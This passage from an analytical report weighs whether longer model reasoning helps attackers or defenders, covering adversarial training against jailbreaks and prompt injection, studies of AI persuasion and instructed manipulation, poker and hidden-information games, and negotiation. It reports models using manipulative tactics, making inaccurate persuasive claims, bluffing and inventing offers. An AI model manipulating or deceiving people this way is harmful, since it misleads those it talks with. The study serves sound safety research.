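In these figures, developers do the training once and it protects the model in every later conversation, while the attack compute is for a single input. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the model's original training compute worked about half the time. After adversarial training that used ten times as much compute as that one attack, the same attack worked less than 10% of the time. The extra training is therefore a good use of compute for a defender who faces thousands of attacks, but not for one who faces only a few.

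The protection was also incomplete. Larger models could resist attacks slightly different from those in training, but no model reliably resisted a form that differed more. This supports the comparison between jailbreaks and missile defence, where stopping one attack leaves many others possible. Wallace and colleagues had better results with varied attacks and much larger models, which suggests that the variety of attacks in training matters as well as the number.

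### If both sides think longer

If longer thinking raises the attacker's and the target's relevant abilities by the same amount on the log-odds scale, the gap between them does not change. Under the capability-gap curve, the attack success rate then stays the same, and it rises only if thinking helps attackers more than it helps their targets.

When the rules are clear, the evidence suggests that thinking longer helps the target more than the attacker. It helps the target find planted instructions and apply the rule against following them, and no gain of similar size has been measured for attackers. When a request is ambiguous, the attacker probably has the advantage, because the target gains little from thinking about unclear rules, while the attacker can use the time to look for versions of the request that the rules only just allow.

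The two sides also receive different feedback. An attacker sees the target's reply within seconds and can change its approach. The target usually receives no feedback on whether its answer did any harm, so it cannot improve in the same way during the conversation. The developer can use successful attacks to retrain the model or add safeguards, but only later.

Longer thinking can also cost the defender more per attack than it costs the attacker. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, 100 of which are attacks, and longer thinking costs one cent per request. Thinking longer about every request costs the service $10,000 a day, or $100 per attack, while an attacker pays one cent to think longer about each message. This is Withers's point about concentrated spending, applied to conversations. The developer can reduce the cost by using a cheap filter to select suspicious requests.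 If it flags 1% of them, longer thinking costs $100 a day, but attacks that the filter misses get no extra thinking. Longer thinking can also improve the answers to ordinary requests, which may offset some of the expense.

A direct test would try all nine combinations of low, medium and high thinking for the attacker and defender. Researchers would first remove the attacker's own refusals, then give it the same number of attempts in each combination. They would run the test once with explicit rules and once with ambiguous ones. If attackers gain more from thinking, their success rate should rise when both models' thinking increases from low to high together. With 200 requests per combination, the margin of error on a difference between two success rates near 50% would be about ±10 percentage points, small enough to detect a large advantage for either side.

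## Persuasion

The attackers' view predicts that longer reasoning will make a model much more persuasive, because the model can plan in private. A persuader can seldom tell whether an argument has worked, so the feedback view predicts only small gains.

Large trials have measured how much AI models change people's minds, but they did not vary how long the models think. The experiments that do vary this use other AI models as listeners, as jailbreaking studies do, and models can be swayed by things that probably wouldn't sway a person.

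### Conversations with people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to argue for it, then rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group who had no such conversation.

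The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people by 11.8 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, with each tenfold increase in training compute adding about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points because of their later training.

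### Choosing among twelve replies

One part of these experiments comes close to inference scaling. At each turn, the system generated 12 possible replies in one experiment and 20 in another, then sent the one that a scoring model predicted would be most persuasive. The scoring model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes in people's views.

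The effects without selection come from a later version of the paper, in which Hackenburg and colleagues added these baselines.

| Models | Replies drawn per turn | Effect without selection | Gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight (two sizes of Llama 3.1) | 12 | 7.3 points | 2.32 points |
| Frontier, average of both experiments | 12 or 20 | 9.8 points | 0.63 points |

Selection made the smaller Llama model at least as persuasive as an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For frontier models, the gain was 0.80 points in the experiment with 20 replies and about zero in the one with 12. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that frontier models' replies may be more alike, which would leave the scoring model less variation to select from.

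Drawing 12 replies instead of one is slightly more than a tenfold increase (log₁₀ 12 ≈ 1.08), so the open-weight models gained about 2.1 points per tenfold increase in replies. These points are on an opinion scale, so they can't be compared with the 11 points per tenfold increase that AISI's results imply for hacking success.

The gain depends on training as well as inference compute. The extra compute during the conversation went into generating more replies, and no model reasoned longer about what to write. The ability to pick a good reply came from training on tens of thousands of earlier conversations. The experiments did not use an untrained model as the judge or systematically vary the number of replies, so they can't show how much the training and the extra replies each contributed.

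A simple calculation shows why the judge matters so much. Suppose the possible replies at one turn differ in their true effect with a standard deviation of σ, and the judge's predictions have a correlation of r with those effects. If both follow a normal distribution, sending the best-scoring of k replies gains, on average,

r × σ × m(k)

compared with sending one at random. Here m(k) is the average value of the highest of k draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.63 for 12 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. If σ is 1 point and r is 0.4, choosing from 12 replies gains 0.65 points and choosing from 1,000 gains 1.3. A perfect judge would gain 1.63 points from only 12.

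Current models achieve a correlation of roughly 0.4 on a related task, predicting how far a conversation will move someone's beliefs. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,035 people discussing everyday questions with GPT-4o, which in some conditions had a hidden aim. Leading models' predictions of how far each person's beliefs would move correlated with the actual changes at about 0.3 to 0.5, and the models consistently underestimated the changes. Those predictions covered different people and topics, and choosing between similar replies to the same person is probably harder.

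### Facts and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight sets of instructions for the persuader. Models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values worked less well than presenting facts. Across the eight sets, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion.

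The most persuasive settings also tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Selecting among 12 replies lowered the accuracy of the open-weight models' claims by 2.2 percentage points. In the combinations of model, training and instructions that persuaded people most, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

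The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that produces many claims quickly may make more mistakes.

The number of claims does not fully explain the benefit of selection either. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation for the open-weight models. At 0.3 points per claim, that would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32-point benefit, although the 0.3 figure comes from comparing instructions and may not hold for individual replies.

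Longer thinking could let a persuader assemble more facts or check them. But it does little to help models recall facts, so without a search tool it might add more claims without improving their accuracy.

Facts may also matter less when the aim is to get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, asked participants to sign real petitions after talking to a model. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Of eight strategies, giving information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures. Neither the strategies nor the models that changed attitudes most produced the most signatures.

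### Models persuading models

*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B with thinking on and off. (This is a different team from the Zhao and colleagues who tested factual recall.) In the main test, after a listener model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, a persuader model wrote one message defending a particular wrong answer. The persuader succeeded if the listener switched to that answer.

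When the listener could not see the persuader's reasoning, thinking gave the persuader no consistent advantage. Turning thinking on lowered the success rate by 8.7 points for Gemini and 2.4 for Qwen, and raised it by 1.7 for Hunyuan. Zhao and colleagues suggest that thinking may have introduced conflicting content into the message. When a model has to defend a wrong answer, its reasoning may bring up problems with that answer. This would be less of a handicap when the topic is a matter of opinion.

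The private-planning argument implies a benefit in this condition, so the result counts against that argument. But the test is narrow, because each persuader sent a single message and could not adapt to the listener's response. The models are also much weaker than those available now.

Showing the listener the reasoning raised success much more, by 21 points on average. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues replaced the reasoning with other text in messages from Hunyuan-7B to another small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

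| What the listener saw | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Argument only | 46.3% |
| Argument and the persuader's reasoning | 65.8% |
| Argument and meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Argument and random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| Argument and its conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Argument and a different model's reasoning about the question | 32.4% |

Showing the reasoning gained 19.5 points, of which padding produced 16.0. The content still mattered somewhat, since reasoning from a different model made the argument less convincing than no reasoning. Zhao and colleagues attribute the rest of the pattern to length bias, a tendency to find longer messages more convincing.

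Increasing the padding from 100 to 1,000 tokens raised the success rate from 52.5% to 67.8%. This gain of about 15 points per tenfold increase is steeper than the hacking curve, even though the padding contains no reasoning. In an experiment where more thinking also produces longer messages, researchers could easily mistake this effect for better persuasion.

Thinking helped the listener more than the persuader. Turning on the listener's thinking lowered the persuader's success by 3.4 points when the persuader's reasoning was hidden and by 10.4 points when it was visible. In a smaller test on matters of opinion, Hunyuan-7B moved 53% of the way towards the persuader's position with thinking on and 87% with it off.

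Resisting persuasion is not always good judgement. The persuader was always wrong in the main test, so a listener that ignored every argument would have done best. A fair test would also include listeners that start with a wrong answer and hear a good argument for the right one.

These results resemble those for prompt injection, where longer thinking helps a target apply a clear rule. A listener that knows the correct answer can likewise check a message against it, but listeners often have no such standard for political questions.

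### The missing test on people

As of December 2026, no published randomised trial appears to have compared the same model's effect on people with thinking on and off. Developers' tests of manipulation have varied factors other than thinking.

The largest study, Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model tried to influence their views on public policy, their investment choices or their preference between two health supplements. In one condition, it had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, it had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. A control group read information cards.

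On public policy, the instruction raised the share of replies containing manipulative tactics from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not make the model significantly more persuasive. It did make the model more persuasive on some measures in the finance and health tests. How often a model tries to manipulate people is therefore a poor guide to how well it succeeds, so a study of inference-time reasoning would need to measure both.

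Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study of 610 people that found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro in their ability to change beliefs and behaviour. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, whereas the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6. Persuasion may have improved more slowly than hacking, but a study of that size could miss a modest improvement, and the models differ in much more than how long they think.

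xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also covers harmful manipulation. The model can run as a single agent or as several working together, so a trial that compared these modes on people would be a useful test of extra compute, though not of longer thinking alone.

In *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies* (2026), agents chose a persuasive strategy before writing each reply. Human raters preferred an agent with detailed descriptions of many strategies to one with a simpler set in 72.5% of comparisons. On another dataset, the two agents wrote similar amounts per turn (117 and 110 tokens), so the strategy descriptions probably mattered more than the amount of planning. The raters judged how persuasive the dialogues seemed, which is different from being persuaded.

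Combining separate studies cannot fill the gap. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that about 76% of the variation in results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. With so much variation, the effect of inference-time reasoning would be hard to separate from the effects of topic or conversation design.

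### What slow and noisy feedback implies

In conversation, a persuader gets some feedback within a minute from the other person's reply. But people may agree out of politeness, or keep arguing after they have begun to change their minds. The persuader usually doesn't find out what the person believes a month later, when more than half of the persuasive effect may have faded.

Even an accurate measurement of one person's opinion is little evidence of which approach is more persuasive. Suppose people's final ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for their initial views, and one approach is 2 points more persuasive than another. Detecting that difference with 80% probability at the 5% significance level takes about 1,570 conversations with each approach.

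A persuader that thinks longer before replying must therefore rely on its own guesses about how the listener will react. It can consider more arguments, but if its guesses are poor, the gain will be small and soon level off, as in the calculation for choosing among replies. A persuader that understands people better would gain more from the same amount of thinking.

Simulated listeners could provide faster feedback. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes one that breaks each message into separate points, updates an estimate of the listener's beliefs and then writes the listener's next reply. A persuader could practise on it thousands of times, much as GPT-Red did on a simulated vending-machine agent. But it might find arguments that work only on the simulation. If the simulated listener had the length bias that Zhao and colleagues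 found, more practice might just produce longer messages.

An organisation that holds millions of conversations can average out the noise and train a better scoring model, as Hackenburg and colleagues did on a smaller scale. It would then gain more from each extra reply it considered. In persuasion, having data from past conversations may therefore be a greater advantage than having a lot of inference-time compute.

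### A trial that would settle the question

The trial would use one model and randomly assign people to four groups. One group would talk to the model with thinking off and another with thinking on but hidden. A third could read the model's reasoning, which should remove much of any benefit from private planning. The fourth would discuss a neutral topic.

Replies in all three persuasion groups would need to be the same length and arrive after the same delay, so that participants could not tell which model was thinking. Half the conversations in each group would also have a limit on the number of factual claims. If thinking helped only without the limit, it would probably work by supplying more facts.

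A trial should use issues that the model is willing to argue about. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on plainly harmful topics, so a trial on those topics would mostly measure refusals. Researchers should measure opinions immediately and a month later, check the accuracy of the model's claims, and record whether people sign a real petition.

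With the same standard deviation of 20 points, about 6,300 people per group, or roughly 25,000 in all, would be enough to detect a difference of 1 point in opinion or about 2.5 percentage points in petition signing. The total is slightly smaller than in the second of Hackenburg and colleagues' three experiments. The test of whether the limit on claims changes the benefit of thinking would be less precise and could detect only differences of about 2 points or more.

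A second experiment could separate the effects of training and inference compute by generating 1, 12 or 100 candidate replies per turn. The persuader would choose among them in half the conversations, and a model trained on past conversations would choose in the other half. If persuasion improved with more candidates only when the trained model chose, extra compute would help a persuader little without such data.

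Researchers would also have to run the same model on mathematics and exploit-finding with thinking on and off. Signing a petition and solving a problem are both yes-or-no outcomes, so researchers could compare how much thinking changes the odds of each. If the attackers' view is right, hidden thinking should raise the odds of signing more than the odds of solving mathematics problems with a similar initial success rate. If the feedback view is right, it should raise the odds of signing less.

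## Negotiation and games with hidden information

Bargaining and poker have clearer outcomes than persuasion, because they end in a price or a number of chips. They also provide another test of the private-planning argument. If it is right, extra reasoning should improve these skills more than it improves work without an opponent.

Computer scientists studied extra reasoning in games with hidden information long before language models could play them. Their work explains why longer reasoning does not automatically help in these games.

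### Why hidden information makes search harder

A chess program can judge a position by looking ahead from it. With best play on both sides, the result depends only on the current position, not on what the player would have done in a different one. The same is true of Hex and Go. The program can therefore spend all its time on the position in front of it.

In poker, the value of a bet also depends on what the player would do with other hands. The opponent cannot see the player's cards, so they have to respond the same way whichever hand the player is betting. A strong hand earns more if the opponent knows the player makes the same bet with weak hands.

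Suppose there is 1 chip in the pot and one bet left to make. The first player is equally likely to hold a hand that is certain to win or one that is certain to lose, and may bet 1 chip. The second player does not know which hand it is, and may call by matching the bet or fold and give up the pot. Let b be the share of bets that are bluffs. A call wins 2 chips against a bluff and loses 1 against a real hand, so on average it gains

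2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1.

This is zero when b is one third. The second player should always fold if the first player bluffs less than that, and always call if the first player bluffs more.

Now let c be the chance that the second player calls. A bluff wins 1 chip if the second player folds and loses 1 if they call, so its average gain is

(1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c.

This is zero when c is one half. When both sides play optimally, the first player bets every winning hand and half of the losing ones, so a third of the bets are bluffs. The second player calls half of all bets.

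| First player's policy with losing hands | Second player's best reply | First player's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluff | Always fold | 0.5 chips |
| Bluff half the time | Calling and folding do equally well | 0.75 chips |
| Always bluff | Always call | 0.5 chips |

With a losing hand, the first player has to choose at random between bluffing and giving up, because always doing one or the other costs a quarter of a chip once the opponent notices. Looking ahead from that hand alone does not reveal this. Against an opponent who calls half the time, bluffing and giving up both gain nothing on average, so a program that examined only the hand it held would have no reason to prefer either. It could settle on never bluffing and become predictable.

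The loss can be worse in other games. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) describes a coin game in which the first player wins 1 if both players choose heads, 2 if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. In the best play for both sides, each chooses heads two thirds of the time. If a program playing as the first player assumes its opponent is doing this, it will find that heads and tails both earn an average of 2/3. If it then always chooses heads, an opponent who switches to tails leaves it with nothing.

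One shortcut is to guess the hidden cards, search as if everyone could see them, and average the results over many guesses. This introduces an error called strategy fusion. The program plans to call when the guessed hand is a bluff and fold when it is strong, but in the real game it cannot tell which it is facing. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested such searches in three small games, using 20 to 1,000 simulated games per decision. Even the improved versions remained much easier to exploit than a strategy from a standard equilibrium solver that had run for only 100 rounds. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own, and the solver approaches one by adjusting its play for all possible hands together.

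### What search did for specialised programs

DeepStack, Libratus and Pluribus beat professional poker players in results published between 2017 and 2019. All three searched during play in a way that accounted for this problem. Libratus and Pluribus started from a rough plan for the whole game (a "blueprint") and computed a more detailed strategy for the part of the game they had reached. DeepStack looked a limited number of moves ahead at each decision and used neural networks to estimate the value of what came after. Each program considered the hands it might have held as well as the one it actually held.

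Libratus still needed preparation even though it searched during play. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that Libratus required over 15 million core-hours of computation (a core-hour is one processor core running for an hour).

A program can search in a way that guarantees its new strategy will be no easier to exploit than the blueprint. It adds an imaginary choice at the start of the part of the game it is about to solve. With each possible hand, the opponent can either play on or take the amount that hand could have earned against the blueprint. The program then looks for a strategy under which playing on is never worth more to the opponent than taking that amount. Kubicek and colleagues call methods with this guarantee safe and those without it unsafe.

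Ataraxos, a program that plays the board game Stratego better than any human, searches more cautiously. Stratego players cannot see the ranks of each other's pieces, and the game is too large for the older methods. At each decision, Ataraxos makes a single small adjustment to its trained strategy, which limits both how much the search can harm its play and how much it can help.

Kubicek and colleagues allowed many adjustments while penalising the program for moving away from the blueprint. If ε is how much a perfect opponent could gain against the blueprint, R is the size of the largest payoffs and η is the strength of the penalty, then re-solving the whole game in this way gives a strategy that a perfect opponent could exploit by at most

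ε + R × √(4ε / η).

A blueprint that cannot be exploited (ε = 0) therefore remains unexploitable. The limit is loose for weaker blueprints. With R = 1 and η = 0.1, a blueprint that loses 0.0001 to a perfect opponent could end up losing 0.06, and one that loses 0.01 could end up losing 0.64.

In practice, the search did much better than this worst case. In small games, it substantially improved weak blueprints and made strong ones only negligibly worse. In Battleship, a program that reasoned during play won more than 80% of its games against an opponent that did not. Extra reasoning can therefore help a lot in games with hidden information, at least when researchers have designed the search for such games. A language model has no search designed this way. It writes about the hand it holds, and any sense of how to balance that hand against the others it could hold has to come from its training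 or its own reasoning.

### Language models playing poker

Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, tested eight language models on Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game made for research, and Limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet. In both games, every model lost to the opponent trained to approach equilibrium play.

The models repeatedly relied on rules of thumb and got basic facts wrong in their written reasoning, and they sometimes acted against their own conclusions. GPT-4o judged a king and a ten to be weak and favored folding, although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning. A small Qwen model correctly concluded that it should fold a ten and a three, but then raised.

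One comparison suggests that models with better written reasoning don't necessarily win more chips at poker. A judge model scored samples of each model's reasoning from 0 to 2. In Leduc hold'em, the reasoning model o4-mini scored 1.80 for using game theory instead of rules of thumb, while GPT-4.1-mini, an ordinary model, scored 0.98. Yet o4-mini lost 2.6 chips on average over 100 games against each of four opponents, while GPT-4.1-mini won 14. In Limit hold'em, both lost about the same amount. Because these are different models and luck has a large effect over 100 games of poker, the result is weak evidence of how longer thinking would affect either model's play.

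Lin and colleagues trained a model to call a poker solver and follow its recommendations, which made it play much better. The solver, rather than the model, works out the balanced strategy.

In PokerSkill, published in May 2026, an ordinary program reads the cards and the betting, picks out relevant advice from a library written by expert players, and lists sensible actions for the language model to choose from. Li and colleagues tested the system at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against GTO Wizard, a program that plays close to equilibrium. They measured results in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. A player who folded every hand would lose about 750 thousandths per hand.

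| Player | Result with a plain prompt | Result with PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| PokerSkill's rules without a language model | none | −132 ± 19 |

The margins are one standard error. The improvements for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are a little over twice the standard error of the difference, so they are probably real, but the improvement for Opus 4.7 could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.5 with the rules also did better than the rules alone, so the model's own choices contributed something.

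All three models used very high thinking settings with PokerSkill, so the study compares prompts and models but not amounts of thinking. Li and colleagues speculate that deeper reasoning may even make unaided play worse, because the model considers more factors without knowing which should determine its play. They point out that newer models did not always do better with a plain prompt. For example, GPT-5.4 lost 178, while GPT-5.3 lost 160. That difference is well within the margin of error, and it is between two models rather than two amounts of thinking, so it gives the idea almost no support.

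Some mistakes happen before any strategic reasoning starts. In one hand, Opus 4.6 held a seven and a four with two more fours on the table, but in its reasoning it described a king and a queen with "no pair". More thinking would help with a mistake like this only if the model used it to recheck its cards.

### Beliefs and actions scored at every decision

The number of chips a player wins or loses depends on both skill and luck, and doesn't show where the player went wrong. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, November 2026) introduced a method that scores each decision separately. At every turn, the researchers recorded the model's action and separately asked it how likely each of the opponent's possible hidden hands was. They compared those beliefs with the probabilities that would be correct if the opponent played an equilibrium strategy, and checked whether the action was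 the best one given the model's stated beliefs.

One study tested three small open-weight models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, in five games including two kinds of poker and Liar's Dice. To match the correct probabilities, the models would have had to move 25% to 29% of their stated probability between possibilities. Their actions fitted their stated beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% expected by chance.

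The models were also predictable. In 10 of 38 combinations of model, game and opponent where equilibrium play changes with the situation, the model never changed its action. This was partly because of how Kingston and colleagues sampled the models' answers. Across a larger set of 46 combinations, adding a little randomness to the sampling cut the number in which the model always took the same action from 16 to 5.

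Extra thinking might help a model act on its beliefs. However, this study did not vary thinking, and its models are far weaker than the leading ones. The model also stated its belief in a separate call, so its action may have followed a different, unstated belief.

### More thinking in unfamiliar card games

Language models are trained on a lot of writing about poker, so their results may partly reflect memorization. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by generating new betting games automatically. In one, each player holds three cards and can peek at one of the opponent's cards at a 50% risk of paying a chip. The players bet, then simultaneously choose Press, Hold or Bluff. Twelve models played over 40,000 matches across 50 such games.

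In four model families, Shadarevian and colleagues also compared the same model at low and high thinking effort on identical deals, which the poker studies did not do. Models in every family won more chips at high effort, by 0.06 to 0.53 chips per game, but the gain was statistically significant only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For comparison, the best and worst models in the tournament were 3.3 chips apart. Seeing the opponent's strategy added about 0.7 chips per game, more than high effort added in any family.

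The content of the extra reasoning may also matter. A judge model classified the players' reasoning. Models tended to win more when they reasoned about hidden cards in games where those cards mattered, and when they planned ahead in games where the best move depended on how the deal would unfold. Reasoning about the opponent did not bring a similar benefit, which fits poorly with the private-planning argument, in which anticipating the opponent is the main advantage. But each match was a single deal against an unknown opponent, so the models had little to base such reasoning on. The finding is also a correlation, because nobody assigned the models a way of reasoning.

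In 27 games small enough to solve exactly, the leading models did as well against an equilibrium opponent as equilibrium play would, while weaker models lost to it. This does not prove that the leading models bluff at the right rate. In the example with one chip in the pot, a player who never bluffs averages 0.75 chips against someone who calls half the time, the same as a player who bluffs correctly. The player who never bluffs does worse only against an opponent who notices the pattern and starts folding, so a model could match an equilibrium opponent and still lose to one that adapts.

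Thinking for longer also helps models look ahead. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the sequences of moves that models considered while playing in a game tournament. GPT-OSS-120B considered more sequences and won more often at high effort than at medium effort. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the extra reasoning. Looking ahead also helps with tasks such as planning a proof, so this result does not favour the attackers' view over the feedback view.

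### Deceiving and detecting

Social-deduction games make lying part of the task. In Among Us, a few secret impostors try to eliminate the other players, the crew. Between rounds, everyone discusses whom to suspect and votes on whether to eject someone. For *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games with Llama 3.2 playing every role.

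Impostors seldom lied outright. They mostly equivocated, giving vague answers that they could later defend, and did so more when others suspected them. Equivocating was not reliably linked to winning, and how much the players said had almost no effect either. The crew won more often when discussions led to ejections, regardless of their length. However, the amount players say doesn't measure how much they reason, and the model they used, Llama 3.2, is weak by current standards.

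Because the same model played both sides, these games cannot show whether it was better at deceiving or at detecting deception. Earlier work cited by Milkowski and Weninger scored the two skills separately, using chess-style ratings, and found that reasoning models often excel at deception but lag at detecting it. If longer thinking causes that gap, the finding would be some of the best evidence for the attackers' view.

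But the cited result compares different models, so their training could explain it. The rules of the game may also contribute. Impostors won more often overall in Milkowski and Weninger's games, and their advantage grew with the number of impostors. An impostor only has to avoid suspicion, while the crew must finish its tasks or get a majority to vote for the right player. To measure the effect of thinking, researchers would have to vary the impostors' thinking time while holding the crew's fixed, then do the reverse. They would then compare each result with the same model's baseline in that role.

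### Bargaining over a supply contract

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies bargaining in a setting where theory predicts what fully rational negotiators would do. A seller makes a product for 30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). The two sides have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and get nothing if they fail.

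Delay is costly. Each negotiator has a patience value δ between 0 and 1, and a profit of π agreed in round t is worth

δ^(t − 1) × π.

A deal in the third round keeps 81% of its value with a patience of 0.9, but only 16% with a patience of 0.4.

Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiated against copies of themselves. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the maximum joint profit before counting delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. After counting delay, they kept 66.2% of the value, compared with 96.4% for the benchmark. Negotiators can therefore agree almost every time and still lose much of the value. The models had been told about the penalty for delay, so the 66.2% figure measures how well they handled it. A real company might lose much less, because a round between AI agents takes seconds.

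Buyers with high demand have a reason to pretend that demand is low, and the models sometimes did. A classifier detected this bluff at an average rate of 13.8% per negotiation among high-demand buyers, compared with 1.3% among buyers whose demand really was low. The models bluffed least when the buyer was impatient, which is when bluffing should, in theory, be most common.

### One negotiator at three levels of effort

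Liang and Xu also ran GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort, with 240 negotiations at each.

| Reasoning effort | Average rounds | Value captured before delay | Value kept after delay | Buyer's share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.95 | 97.2% | 70.7% | 41.4% |
| Medium | 2.68 | 98.2% | 76.9% | 37.9% |
| High | 2.53 | 97.7% | 78.5% | 36.5% |

More effort led to faster agreement, which reduced the value lost through delay. Most of the gain came between low and medium effort, and the further gain at high effort was not statistically significant. Contract quality before delay losses hardly changed, but at 97% it had little room to improve.

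More reasoning made GPT-5.2 negotiate faster, but comparing different models would have suggested that better negotiators are slower. The most capable models in the study averaged 3.25 rounds and the least capable averaged 2.75.

The buyer's share fell by 4.9 percentage points from low to high effort, but this change is uncertain. The published test statistics imply that the share had a standard deviation of about 26 points across negotiations, which gives the fall a margin of error of nearly ±5 points. The fall was not significant after Liang and Xu corrected for multiple comparisons.

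Even a significant change would not have shown that thinking gives a negotiator an advantage. Both sides used GPT-5.2 at the same effort, so the buyer and the seller would have shared any gain in bargaining skill. The experiment measures whether two negotiators waste less when both think longer, which is closer to a test of cooperation than of adversarial skill.

Stronger models sometimes gained at the expense of weaker ones. When GPT-5-mini was the seller, a GPT-5-mini buyer got 41.9% of the profit and a GPT-5.2 buyer got 52.3%. This pattern did not hold across companies. Alibaba's most capable model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27.3% of the profit when it sold to top models from OpenAI and Google. The announced patience values mattered far more than model strength or company, accounting for 90% of the explained variation in the buyer's share.

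Reasoning models seemed to have their largest advantage in avoiding bad deals. The two models without reasoning, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 36.2% and 20.0% of cases. The rate was at or near zero for the seven reasoning models. But the two models without reasoning were also the oldest, and checking that a contract makes a profit is ordinary arithmetic. If reasoning caused the difference, it did so by improving the models' math more than their strategy.

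### Knowing what the other side wants

A negotiator who learns the other side's priorities should be able to give way on points that matter little to them and demand something valuable in return. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested whether reasoning models do this. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated the sale of a car, with ten terms including price, delivery date and warranty. In some conditions, one or both received a ranked summary of the other's priorities.

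The models understood information about the other side's priorities and mentioned it early in their private reasoning, but it did not reliably help them. When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side knew them. Sellers tended to use the information to please the buyer without asking for enough in return. The final agreements also depended much more on the first price either side mentioned than on what each side valued.

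Cosentino and colleagues then made the models write a plan before each offer, naming something to concede and something to demand. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. The instruction added a particular kind of reasoning rather than more thinking time, so the result is only indirect evidence about inference-time compute. But it weakens the idea that models bargain badly only because they don't plan.

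A negotiator can bargain poorly because it misjudges the other side or because it misuses what it knows. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests for these two problems separately. A model bargains over a price with a simulated opponent whose rules the researchers know exactly. It does this once without help, once with the correct probabilities for the opponent's hidden limits and urgency, and once with the hidden facts themselves. If the probabilities improve its bargaining, the model had drawn poor conclusions from the opponent's offers. If it still falls short of the best possible policy when given the hidden facts, it is failing to act on what it knows.

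In a study of thirteen models, nearly all closed deals when a deal was possible, but they differed widely in how much of the available profit they obtained. The study compared models without varying how long each one thought. Running the same test at several effort levels would show whether longer thinking helps a model understand its opponent or act on that understanding.

Earlier and smaller models bargained less flexibly than people. In *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), people and models negotiated a house sale in which the seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. People typically settled in the middle, at $230,000. Two of the four models settled at the seller's minimum, and models largely ignored changes in which side had the stronger position. The reasoning model o4-mini made up alternative offers in 7% of negotiations, compared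 with 3% for people. Each model bargained with a copy of itself, so we can't tell from the final prices whether making up offers helped. The study also compares different models, so it does not show that reasoning made o4-mini more likely to lie.

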